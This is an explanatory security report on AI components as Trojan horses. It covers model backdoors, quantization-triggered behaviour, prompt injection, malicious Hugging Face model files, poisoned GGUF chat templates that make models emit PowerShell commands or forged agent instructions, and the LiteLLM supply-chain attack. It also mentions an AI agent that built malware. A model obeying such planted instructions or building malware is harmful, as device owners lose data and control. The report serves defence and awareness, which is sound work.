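# AI components in everyday devices as a way in for attackers: the Trojan horse risk

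## How AI gets into devices, and what makes it like a Trojan horse

Phones, laptops, cars, cameras and office software now contain artificial intelligence (AI). Owners notice some of it, such as a voice assistant, but much of it works in the background, filtering spam or cleaning up sound on a call. An AI component is any part of a product that exists to run AI: a model, the file that holds it, the software library that runs it, the chip that speeds it up, or an assistant built on the model. These parts often come from companies the owner has never heard of, and they work inside a device that holds the owner's messages, photographs and passwords. An attacker who can tamper with one of them, or trick it, has a way into the device. Security writers compare this risk to the Trojan horse, the wooden horse of Greek legend that the people of Troy pulled into their city with enemy soldiers inside.

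### The AI components of a phone

Recent Android phones have a system service called AICore that runs AI features on the phone. Google's help page for phone owners, *About Android AICore*, lists speech transcription, summaries of recordings, suggested replies in WhatsApp and other messaging apps, and scam message detection. AICore runs Gemini Nano, a language model small enough for a phone, and installs new versions of it in the background. In *Gemma 4*, a post for Android developers, McCullough (2026) reported that over 140 million devices had Gemini Nano.

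Such a model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The phone converts incoming text or sound into a list of numbers, and its processor combines that list with the weights in layers of arithmetic to produce a prediction, such as the next word. Phones have little spare memory, so developers usually round the weights, a step called quantization. In its standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reports that this typically reduces each weight from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

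Google supplies the weights of Gemini Nano. Other app makers often start from an open-weight model, which they download from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. Anyone can download, change and republish the weights of such a model. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. The two kinds of model can overlap. According to McCullough, the next generation of Gemini Nano is based on Gemma 4, an open model.

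A model file contains more than the model's weights. In GGUF, one common format, the file has a short header, then a block of settings, then the weights, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026). The settings include the chat template, a piece of text that sets how the software formats each conversation before the model processes it. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* compares the template to a translator that turns a list of messages into one continuous text, with markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. The software loads the template automatically along with the weights. Anyone with ordinary file-editing tools can change the template without changing the weights, so the person who last packaged the file, and not only the laboratory that trained the model, can affect what the model receives.

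A library then runs the model. An AI accelerator, which is a chip or part of a chip designed for the model's arithmetic, makes it fast enough to be useful. In phones, the accelerator is usually called an NPU (neural processing unit). Google (2026) lists itself, MediaTek and Qualcomm as suppliers of accelerators for its on-device preview of Gemma 4.

*Building real-world on-device AI with LiteRT and NPU* (Parikh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcription product that depends on several companies. Argmax sells app makers a speech-recognition kit for Android that can run Parakeet, a speech model from NVIDIA, using Google's LiteRT library. Google's app store delivers the model and the library as a separate download, matched to the phone's chip. Heidi Health, an Argmax customer, uses the kit for live transcription. On a phone with a Qualcomm chip, a person who installs Heidi Health's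 app therefore relies on at least five companies, and has knowingly chosen perhaps one or two of them.

The last component is the assistant. A model by itself only produces output. An assistant is the software around the model that feeds it the owner's data and turns its output into actions, such as adding an appointment or sending a message. An AI system that takes such actions is called an agent. In *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the model with the system, and point out that ChatGPT is a large piece of software with a language model at its centre. The difference matters for security because the permissions belong to the system. Google keeps AICore's permissions narrow. According to its *Gemini Nano* documentation, the service has no direct internet access, is isolated from most other software on the phone and stores no record of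 what it processes. An assistant that can search every message and send new ones can do far more, even if the model inside is the same.

These contributors make up the supply chain, meaning everyone and everything that contributes to a product before it reaches its user. Ordinary software has one too. According to NIST, AI inherits the weaknesses of that chain and adds dependencies of its own, including training data, third-party models and plug-ins. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States sort the places where an attacker can get at an AI system into models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware. They consider break-ins at these points often more practical than the mathematically refined attacks that much of the academic literature describes, provided the attacker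 can get access.

### What a Trojan horse is in computing

The first Unix manual, in 1971, already used the term "Trojan horse" without explaining it. NIST's glossary of security terms defines a *trojan horse* as a program that appears useful but also has a hidden and potentially malicious function that gets past security mechanisms, "sometimes by exploiting legitimate authorizations" of whoever runs it. For example, a free game might secretly copy the player's address book. The player installs the game willingly, and if they have also allowed it to see the address book, it can copy the contacts without breaking any security protection.

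A virus copies itself into other files and spreads from there, whereas a Trojan horse generally stays where its victim put it and depends on the victim wanting it. An ordinary bug, unlike a Trojan horse, is unintentional. Bugs can do just as much damage, and attackers look for them all the time, but someone who plants a hidden function also arranges for it to stay out of sight during testing, which a programmer who makes a mistake does not do.

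Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, popularized the term "Trojan horse" in his 1983 Turing Award lecture. He asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the program. His question is harder to answer for AI models because inspection, the alternative to trust, works less well on them than on ordinary programs.

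### Why a model is harder to inspect than a program

A skilled reader can go through a program's source code line by line. If the game copies the address book, some line makes it do so, however well its author has disguised it. A model's behaviour comes from all its weights acting together. The Parakeet speech model has roughly 600 million weights, and no single one makes it transcribe a particular word or leave it out. NIST therefore warns that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source software.

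The remaining safeguard is mostly testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A vocabulary of 1,000 common words allows 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences of ten words. Most are nonsense, but a model still processes them, and a tester who tried a million sequences every second would need about 30 million billion years to try them all. If a model misbehaves on only a handful of them, even a test that samples millions will almost certainly miss the problem.

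Quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights, creates a risk that matters particularly for phones. NIST reports that an attacker can prepare a language model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once someone quantizes it by a widely used method. A reviewer who examined only the original would approve a model that behaves differently on the phone.

Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures and checksums, which let a developer confirm that a file comes from its stated publisher and that nobody has altered it since. These checks do not show that the publisher's version was clean. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of 18 language models, Tanveer (2026) starts from this gap, noting that a developer can take a model from a public hub, connect it to tools that act on the world and put it into use without anyone having screened the weights.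 Tanveer combines several screening methods, including comparing weights, searching for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour and measuring the model's internal activity. Inspection is therefore harder but still possible, although NIST also cites theoretical work on hidden behaviours that no test could detect, and notes that nobody has yet shown these to be practical.

### Three uses of the comparison

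People use "Trojan horse" to mean different things. The simplest is a model package that carries malicious code. *Trojans in AI models*, an article by the security company Kaspersky, explains that some model file formats can contain program code, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. Attackers have used this on Hugging Face. The model itself may work perfectly well. The old definition applies directly, since the victim wants the model and gets a malicious program with it. Because the harm lies in code, people who know how to examine code have something to look for. The same is true of a library with a malicious addition.

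Kaspersky also uses the name for a model that has a hidden behaviour but contains no malicious code. This is usually called a backdoor, a behaviour that someone deliberately hides in a model and that stays inactive until a set condition occurs. The trigger is that condition or the input that creates it, and the payload is the harmful action or code that an attack delivers. In one demonstration Kaspersky describes, researchers altered a model that detects objects in video so that it overlooked people whenever a cup was also in the picture. The cup was the trigger, and the failure to detect people was the payload. Attackers can also create a backdoor by training the model on doctored examples. Chips can contain something similar called a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that someone adds during design or manufacture.

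Researchers judge a backdoor by clean accuracy, which is the tampered model's performance on ordinary inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Suppose a phone's scam filter correctly sorts 960 of 1,000 ordinary messages, and an attacker's tampered version correctly sorts 955 of them. The tampered filter's clean accuracy is 95.5%, compared with 96% for the original. The attacker then writes 200 scam messages containing the trigger, a certain phrase, and the tampered filter lets 190 of them through as safe, for an attack success rate of 95%. The original filter lets through only 8 of the 200, so the attack succeeds because of the phrase rather than a general weakness in the filter.

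A buyer who tests the tampered filter on ordinary messages sees 95.5% and has no reason for alarm, since another batch of 1,000 messages could easily shift the score by half a point. The test is also unlikely to include the trigger phrase by accident. If the phrase occurs in one ordinary message in a million, a test of 1,000 messages has about one chance in a thousand of containing it, and a single wrong answer would look like any other error. Under NIST's definition of a Trojan in machine learning, the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's odd behaviour would make its users suspicious. High accuracy on ordinary messages is therefore no sign of safety, since a competent attacker aims for it.

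The comparison also appears where an outsider turns an untampered component against its owner. One way to do this is with an adversarial input, which someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make an unmodified model err. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example from 2013, in which faint noise added to a photograph of a school bus led a model to classify it as an ostrich. An adversarial input can look just like a trigger, but it exploits a weakness that nobody planted, whereas a trigger works because somebody tampered with the model beforehand.

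Prompt injection is a weakness specific to language models. An attacker plants instructions in content that an AI processes, and the AI follows them as if its user had given them. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*: a job applicant hides a line in a CV that orders the recruiter's software to approve the application. David C attributes the problem to the way a language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text. The model predicts what comes next from all of it, with no firm boundary between instructions and other content.

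NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. David C agrees that the two look similar but thinks the comparison misleads engineers. Database software can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model has no such separation, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C prefers to call the model a confused deputy, the established term for a trusted component tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a phone's assistant may have permission to read the owner's messages. A stranger does not, but can send a text for the assistant to summarise. On this view, the stranger could, in the worst case, use every tool the assistant has. It is then more sensible to limit what the assistant can do while it handles a stranger's text than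 to search for suspicious phrases, which an attacker can keep rewording.

The Trojan horse comparison fits this use imperfectly, because nobody has hidden anything in the assistant and its supplier has delivered what the owner wanted. The hostile input comes later and from elsewhere, in a message or a sound. But the part of NIST's definition about exploiting legitimate authorizations describes the tricked assistant rather well.

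### AI as the target and AI as the channel

An attack can target an AI component or use it to reach something else. Someone who copies a company's model to avoid paying for it is targeting the AI, and the owner of a phone that runs the model may lose nothing. Schröer and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which an email contains an instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to add the three previous emails to its summary. The attacker manipulates the model to get the emails. With a malicious model file, the attacker does not need to manipulate the model at all, because the code in the file runs regardless of how well the model works. Schröer and colleagues themselves draw a related distinction, between attacks on AI and attacks that criminals carry out using AI, such as phishing messages written by a chatbot. Attacks that use AI in this way do not require any AI in the victim's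 device.

Research on AI in devices has leaned towards protecting the model as property. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 on the security of models that run on phones and similar devices. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with intellectual property, mainly model theft, but half of the proposed defences addressed it. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but the reviewers found no papers on defending against them. Model theft mainly harms the developer, while an adversarial input can harm the phone's owner by getting a scam message past the filter.

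## Malware in model files on Hugging Face, 2026

Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, each in its own repository, a folder that holds the model file, a description and often a few scripts for running the model. Anyone with an account can publish a repository. In 2026 criminals used such repositories to try to steal passwords and cryptocurrency from people looking for a model. In May they put the malicious code in a script next to the model, and in November they put it inside the model file itself, which far fewer people would think to check.

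### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May an imitation named Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, and the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in it that day. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Their one important change was to ask users to download the whole repository and run a script from it.

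The script first ran decoy code that printed fake training results, so that it looked like a program loading a model. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website, using a function whose name suggested that it checked the download for tampering. Because the command was stored on that website, the attackers could switch malware at any time without changing the repository, and someone who read every file in the repository would not have seen the malware itself.

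The command ran in a hidden window and downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights through the normal Windows prompt. With those rights, the script set Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore the next file in the chain. It then ran that file through a scheduled task with a name similar to the Microsoft Edge browser updater's, and deleted the task seconds later. The hidden command worked only on Windows and failed without an error message on Mac and Linux computers.

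The last file was an infostealer, a program that collects valuable data and sends it to the attacker. It took saved passwords and cookies from web browsers, account data from the chat service Discord, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots of every monitor. The scheduled task did not survive a restart, but a single run could be enough to steal the data. Websites use session cookies to recognise people who have already logged in, so a thief with one may get into the account without a password or a second security code. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer before logging in to anything from it.

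The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considered both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. This is direct evidence only about the likes, but downloads are no harder to fake, since a program can request the same file thousands of times. Even a genuine download did no harm until someone ran the repository's script on a Windows computer. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, nevertheless wrote of malware reaching more than 240,000 computers. HiddenLayer gave no figure for infected machines, and the true number could be a small fraction of the download count.

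The false numbers probably still helped the attackers, because a visitor who sees a model at the top of the trending list, with hundreds of likes, will tend to assume that many others have tried it without trouble. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that the attackers inflated the numbers for this reason.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six others under a different account, whose names borrowed from well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Their owner uploaded all six on 24 April, about two weeks before the discovery.

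### Ordinary malware with an AI label

This arguably has little to do with AI. The infostealer would have worked just as well disguised as a video game, and the malicious script did not need a model. HiddenLayer found that one of the servers had also distributed malware connected with a fake package on npm, a site where JavaScript programmers share code. The attackers may simply have been targeting whatever programmers were downloading that spring.

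Some other cases on Hugging Face fit the sceptic's description even better. The security company Bitdefender found criminals using the site to store thousands of variants of an Android program that stole payment details. Victims installed a fake security app, which fetched the malware from Hugging Face. The Russian outlet CNews' *Тысячи вариантов ворующего деньги трояна для Android раздавались с легальной платформы ИИ* (2026) quotes Nikita Pavlov, of the security company SEQ, who called the malware a fairly typical tool for stealing payment data and thought it got in mainly by deceiving the user. In late November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, researchers at the software company JFrog found 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that led people to malware posing as cheats for the game Roblox. In both campaigns, Hugging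 Face was just a website with a good reputation, and the victims were not trying to get a model.

The people who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter wanted an AI component and received a malicious one, which is a Trojan horse in the oldest sense of the term. The attackers could also exploit a habit among people who try out new models. A model file does nothing until a program loads it, so these people often run loading scripts written by strangers, and a request to run one more would not have seemed odd.

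The sceptic is still right about the malware and the remedy. Someone could have avoided the infection by noticing that the account was not OpenAI's, or by reading the script before running it, and neither precaution requires knowing how models work. Avoiding an attack in the model file itself is more likely to require that knowledge.

### Pickle and the formats that replaced it

For years many developers saved their models with pickle, a Python module. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. These can call functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Opening a pickle file therefore runs a small program written by whoever made the file. As heise online's *Hugging Face* points out, Hugging Face warns about this in its documentation. The platform also checks uploads with Picklescan, a tool that looks for functions on a list of dangerous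 ones.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models that had got past Picklescan, and named the technique nullifAI. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the files were deliberately broken, with the malicious instructions placed before the break. Python runs the instructions in a pickle file one after another, so it had already run the harmful part by the time it reached the break. Picklescan reported an error at the same point and failed to flag the dangerous functions before it.

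The harmful part opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer. Screenshots of the repositories suggest they had been online for more than eight months. The uploader may only have been testing the method, since the models did not imitate any popular product and used an unusual compression format that PyTorch, the standard library for such files, could not open normally. Hugging Face removed the models and improved Picklescan's handling of broken files.

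The fix addressed only this one trick. ReversingLabs argues that a list of forbidden functions will always lag behind attackers, and cites the company Checkmarx, which found functions missing from the list that could run code. Pickle malware kept appearing. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10-kilobyte pickle file and no weights. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet scanned it.

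A better solution is a file format that doesn't store executable code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of how to arrange them, so a program that opens the file copies numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. GGUF also stores the weights as data. A safetensors copy of a model is clearly safer than a pickle copy.

However, this protection covers only the weights file, and a repository usually contains other files. In November 2026, JFrog found a fake Llama model whose settings file directed the loading software to the attacker's own Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) notes that if the user had switched on an option to trust code from the repository, this code ran before the software read any weights, so their format made no difference. The AI agent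 that built the malware infected its own machine 14 seconds after the upload. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

A data file can also exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Ollama is a popular program for running models locally, and versions before 0.17.1 did not check whether the size stated in a GGUF file was correct. If the stated size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory, which could contain passwords for other services or other people's conversations. The bug likely affected over 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). It was not a Trojan horse, because the attacker would send the file directly to an exposed server and nobody would have to choose to download the model. An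 update fixes a bug of this kind, but the attackers of November 2026 did not need such a bug.

### Five poisoned GGUF models

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, a researcher who publishes under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all containing GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) traces them to two campaigns. The account Mir2k published two models containing a Windows trojan, and the account timdedid published three aimed at AI agents.

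Most of the models were labelled "uncensored", a term for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The label was clever bait because laboratories seldom offer uncensored versions of their models, so people who want one can't follow the usual advice to download it from the laboratory and have to get it from a stranger. The attackers also used the names of models that had not been officially released, as the Hong Kong journalist 黃 reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, and so caught people who were searching for them early.

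The hidden data in the Mir2k models sits after the weights, in a part of the GGUF file that programs such as Ollama don't read. GGUF stores weights in blocks called tensors, and the start of the file lists the size and position of each one. A program uses this list to find and load the tensors, then stops. Data added after the last tensor isn't on the list, so the program never reads it and shows no error.

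Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the trojan took up 11.47 megabytes. One of the two models has about nine billion weights, which fill 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so the trojan made the file roughly 0.25 percent larger, too little for anyone to notice. In the other model, the attackers also compressed the trojan, which removes the bytes a scanner uses to recognise a Windows program.

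A program stored in this way does nothing until something extracts it from the model file and starts it. The attackers used the chat template for this. On 26 November they replaced the templates of both models with a version that added a hidden instruction to every conversation. It told the model to begin each reply with a command for PowerShell, the command-line tool in Windows. Anyone who ran that command would extract the trojan and start it. The rest of the reply was a normal answer to the user's question.

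Reports disagree about whether the user had to do anything. A Japanese article, HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, says the malware runs as soon as an application loads the new template. Düzgün's own summary describes a template that makes the model print the command, and printing a command does not run it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, states that chatting with the model does not infect the computer and that the user has to run the suggested command. 黃 likewise describes users copying the command and pasting it into a terminal.

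Research on GGUF supports the second version. JFrog knows of only one case in which loading a GGUF file could make a template run code on the computer. The cause was a flaw in old versions of the llama-cpp-python library, which newer versions and other programs such as Ollama do not have. In ordinary use, a template produces text for the model, which then produces text for the user.

The first campaign relied on persuasion, much like the Roblox scam, in which a web page told visitors to paste a command to install their cheat. People know to be wary of strange websites, but this command came from a model running on their own computer, possibly with no internet connection, and it looked like a technical fix. It also appeared in every reply, so users who ignored it at first would keep seeing it.

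Waiting also helped the attackers because anyone who read the template before 26 November would have found nothing wrong with it. Reports differ on when the models were uploaded. HeadTopics gives 14 and 16 November, and Faisal gives 22 and 24 November. They also differ on what the early files contained. 黃 describes them as completely clean, but HeadTopics reports that both models contained the trojan from the start, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) also reports it in the earlier downloads. The trojan was more likely there from the start, since Düzgün's heading for the campaign is "Plant First and Arm Later". Anyone who downloaded one of the models in its first days therefore probably has the trojan on disk, in a file whose template contains no suggestion to start it.

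Düzgün calls the trojan ollie, a name close to Ollama's. It sets itself to start with Windows, copies saved passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, and targets the cryptocurrency wallets MetaMask and Phantom. It can also record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. It communicates over Tor, a network that hides where traffic is going, and uses the processor to mine the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle. None of this requires AI, and the sceptic is right that ollie is ordinary malware, but its delivery to the user depended on a language model following its template.

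### The variant aimed at agents

When a user's message contained a common phrase, the templates in the timdedid models added a forged system instruction to download a script from the internet and run it. Developers normally use system instructions to tell a model how to behave. The models contained no trojan. The forged instruction would achieve little in a plain chat program, where the model can only write text. But a coding agent can run commands in a terminal, and if its owner lets it do so without asking each time, the script could run before the owner notices. Düzgün could not establish what the script did, and there are no reports of an agent running it.

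Of all the variants, this one is the hardest to dismiss as ordinary malware. The harmful part is a sentence in plain language, which works only if a language model reads it and can act on it. An agent that did so would be a confused deputy.

A poisoned template comes with the model and applies to whatever the owner types, even on a computer that never opens a stranger's file. A cautious developer might guard against prompt injection by restricting the agent only while it handles a stranger's text, but that would not help against a poisoned template. The owner would have to require approval for risky commands all the time.

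By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads, 1,946 for the two with the trojan and 482 for the three aimed at agents. Düzgün's title describes these downloads as victims, but the same caution applies as in May. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model still had to run the command on Windows, and a timdedid model was dangerous only to people who connected it to an agent. The download counts do look more natural than 244,000 in 18 hours.

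Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That did not remove the files from other sites or from the computers of people who already had them. On the same day, the German site KIberblick, in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads. KIberblick compared the file's digital fingerprint with the one Düzgün had published, and the two matched.

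### What scanning can and cannot find

The weakness in templates was already known in November. In July 2025 the security company Pillar Security (2025) had warned that an attacker could add hidden instructions to a GGUF file's template that take effect only when the user asks certain questions, so a test with other questions would show nothing unusual. The company's technical post, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, adds that an attacker can make Hugging Face's website display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, so reading the template online would not reveal the hidden instructions.

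Pillar Security reported this in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. According to Pillar, their replies indicated that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet the models they download. Pillar sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. But the follow-up work was extensive. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports on template backdoors in 18 models and four of the programs that run them.

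The platforms' position has some merit. Templates exist to add text to conversations, and many honest developers use them to give a model standing instructions. An unwanted instruction doesn't break the format's rules. NeuralTrust, another security company, gives this as the reason poisoned templates pass Hugging Face's malware scans and its checks for dangerous pickle files. Those tools look for code that attacks the computer.

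The November scan makes it harder to justify leaving all the checking to users. Düzgün checked 226,310 GGUF repositories holding 2.56 petabytes of weights, or about 11 gigabytes each on average. This does not require downloading all the weights, because the template is near the beginning of a GGUF file and any added data is at the end. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, can examine a file on Hugging Face without downloading the weights. If an independent researcher can check every GGUF repository on the site, the company that hosts them can presumably check each upload. It would also have to check again after every change, since the Mir2k templates were harmless until the update.

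The number of malicious models that such checks find depends heavily on what they count. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3% of the models, but "suspicious" can include files that use a risky function for an innocent reason. Düzgün reported only models with a clearly malicious purpose, and found five. An undated audit, *Canary*, lists 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. The audit covered any template that secretly rewrites or suppresses what the model tells the user, a broader category than templates that try to install malware.

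A template that contains a PowerShell command or an instruction to download a script stands out to a person or program looking for such things. A template that steers the model towards a particular company's product, or leaves out a safety warning when a certain subject comes up, would be much harder to spot, because the added text might read like any developer's house style. Switching from GGUF to safetensors does not prevent poisoned templates, because safetensors models take their chat template from a separate settings file, which an attacker can poison just as easily. The switch does rule out the Mir2k hiding place, since safetensors does not allow extra data at the end of the file, according to Spectrum Security analysts cited by 黃.

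For people who have already downloaded a GGUF model, GGUF Radar can produce a copy without the added data. The copy keeps the original weights, so it would also keep any harmful behaviour trained into them. 黃 also passes on simpler advice, which is never to paste a command into a terminal just because a model suggested it, and to turn off any setting that lets an agent run commands without confirmation. Each precaution would have stopped the corresponding attack in November.

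## The compromised LiteLLM library, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, criminals published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many developers already used. These appeared under the library's real name, in the place where developers normally get it. The criminals on Hugging Face, by contrast, had to lure people to a model from an unfamiliar account.

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many AI providers in one format. OpenAI, Google and their competitors each expect a slightly different format, and LiteLLM converts each request to the right one, so a developer can switch models without rewriting the program. It connects users to more than 100 language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026). A developer can build it into an app, or a company can run it as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from all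 the company's staff and programs.

Each request has to include an API key, a long password that identifies the customer to bill. A gateway may therefore hold keys for every AI provider a company pays. On a developer's laptop, LiteLLM runs with the developer's own permissions, so malicious code inside it can also read files unrelated to AI. Some of these developers never chose LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that tools for building agents may have installed it automatically.

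### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses and leaked passwords. Developers often run it in a build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish a new version of their software. Xakep's *Взлом Trivy. Как атака на сканер уязвимостей привела к эффекту домино* (2026) points out that organisations trust Trivy more than an ordinary program because it is a security tool, so they give it greater privileges.

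Trivy's source code is on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to a public project. One of Trivy's automated checks ran code from such proposals with the project's privileges. An automated analyser flagged this in November 2025, but according to Xakep the developers ignored the warning. In February 2026 an autonomous bot named hackerbot-claw used the flaw to steal an access token, a string that works like a password, from an account that Aqua's automation used. It is unclear whether the bot belonged to TeamPCP, the criminal group blamed for the later attacks, or the group acquired the access afterwards.

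Aqua announced the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials as they appeared. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.

That version stole credentials from the pipelines that ran it, some of which let the attackers publish other people's software. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to dozens of packages on npm, then to the security company Checkmarx on 23 March and LiteLLM a day later.

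Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to install, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. When the malicious Trivy ran its scan, it could read those passwords. The attackers could then upload packages to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python programmers install libraries, without changing LiteLLM's source code or going through its release process.

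### The two malicious versions

The first compromised version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in the gateway part of LiteLLM and ran only when a program loaded that part. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards and added a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts. Any Python program on a computer with this version could set off the malware, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

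Both versions collected cryptocurrency wallets, cloud and database passwords, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and the settings in which programs often store API keys. They encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and installed a background service that kept checking another server for programs to run. Uninstalling LiteLLM was therefore not enough, and Datadog advised replacing every credential the malware could have reached.

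Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the package badly disrupted a local machine. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the package had crashed inside Cursor, a code editor. PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined LiteLLM, which stopped further downloads. By 16:00 UTC the two malicious versions were gone from the site.

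### Downloads and victims

LiteLLM's maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in that time. PyPI's figure is more plausible. Developers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, the rate would be about 780 a minute. That is a little under half the usual rate, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations simply took the newest version.

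The number of infected machines is unknown. It could be lower than the number of downloads, because a build pipeline may download the same package every time it runs, and version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the gateway. It could also be higher, because a company that keeps its own copy of PyPI packages could have passed one download on to many computers.

Better evidence emerged in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, reported a similar number of exposed organisations. A company's domain in the archive suggests that the malware found something connected with that company,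 but does not show that anyone used it to break in. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions 434,000 affected pipelines. That is more than three times the number of downloads, so it can hardly be a count of pipelines that each downloaded the malware from PyPI.

The Australian Federal Police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). CloudSEK counts more organisations for LiteLLM alone, so the police are probably using a stricter definition of a victim. On 26 August they arrested two men in Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with computer offences. Police allege that both belonged to TeamPCP.

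### What would have stopped it

A developer who checked the package's name and publisher would have found nothing wrong, because the attackers had used the real LiteLLM project's publishing token. Most malware on PyPI arrives in newly created packages, some with names one typing error away from a popular one, and a careful developer can spot those. A checksum would not have helped either, because the published file was malicious. The one visible clue was that LiteLLM's GitHub page had no matching release, but developers rarely compare a package with its source code before installing it.

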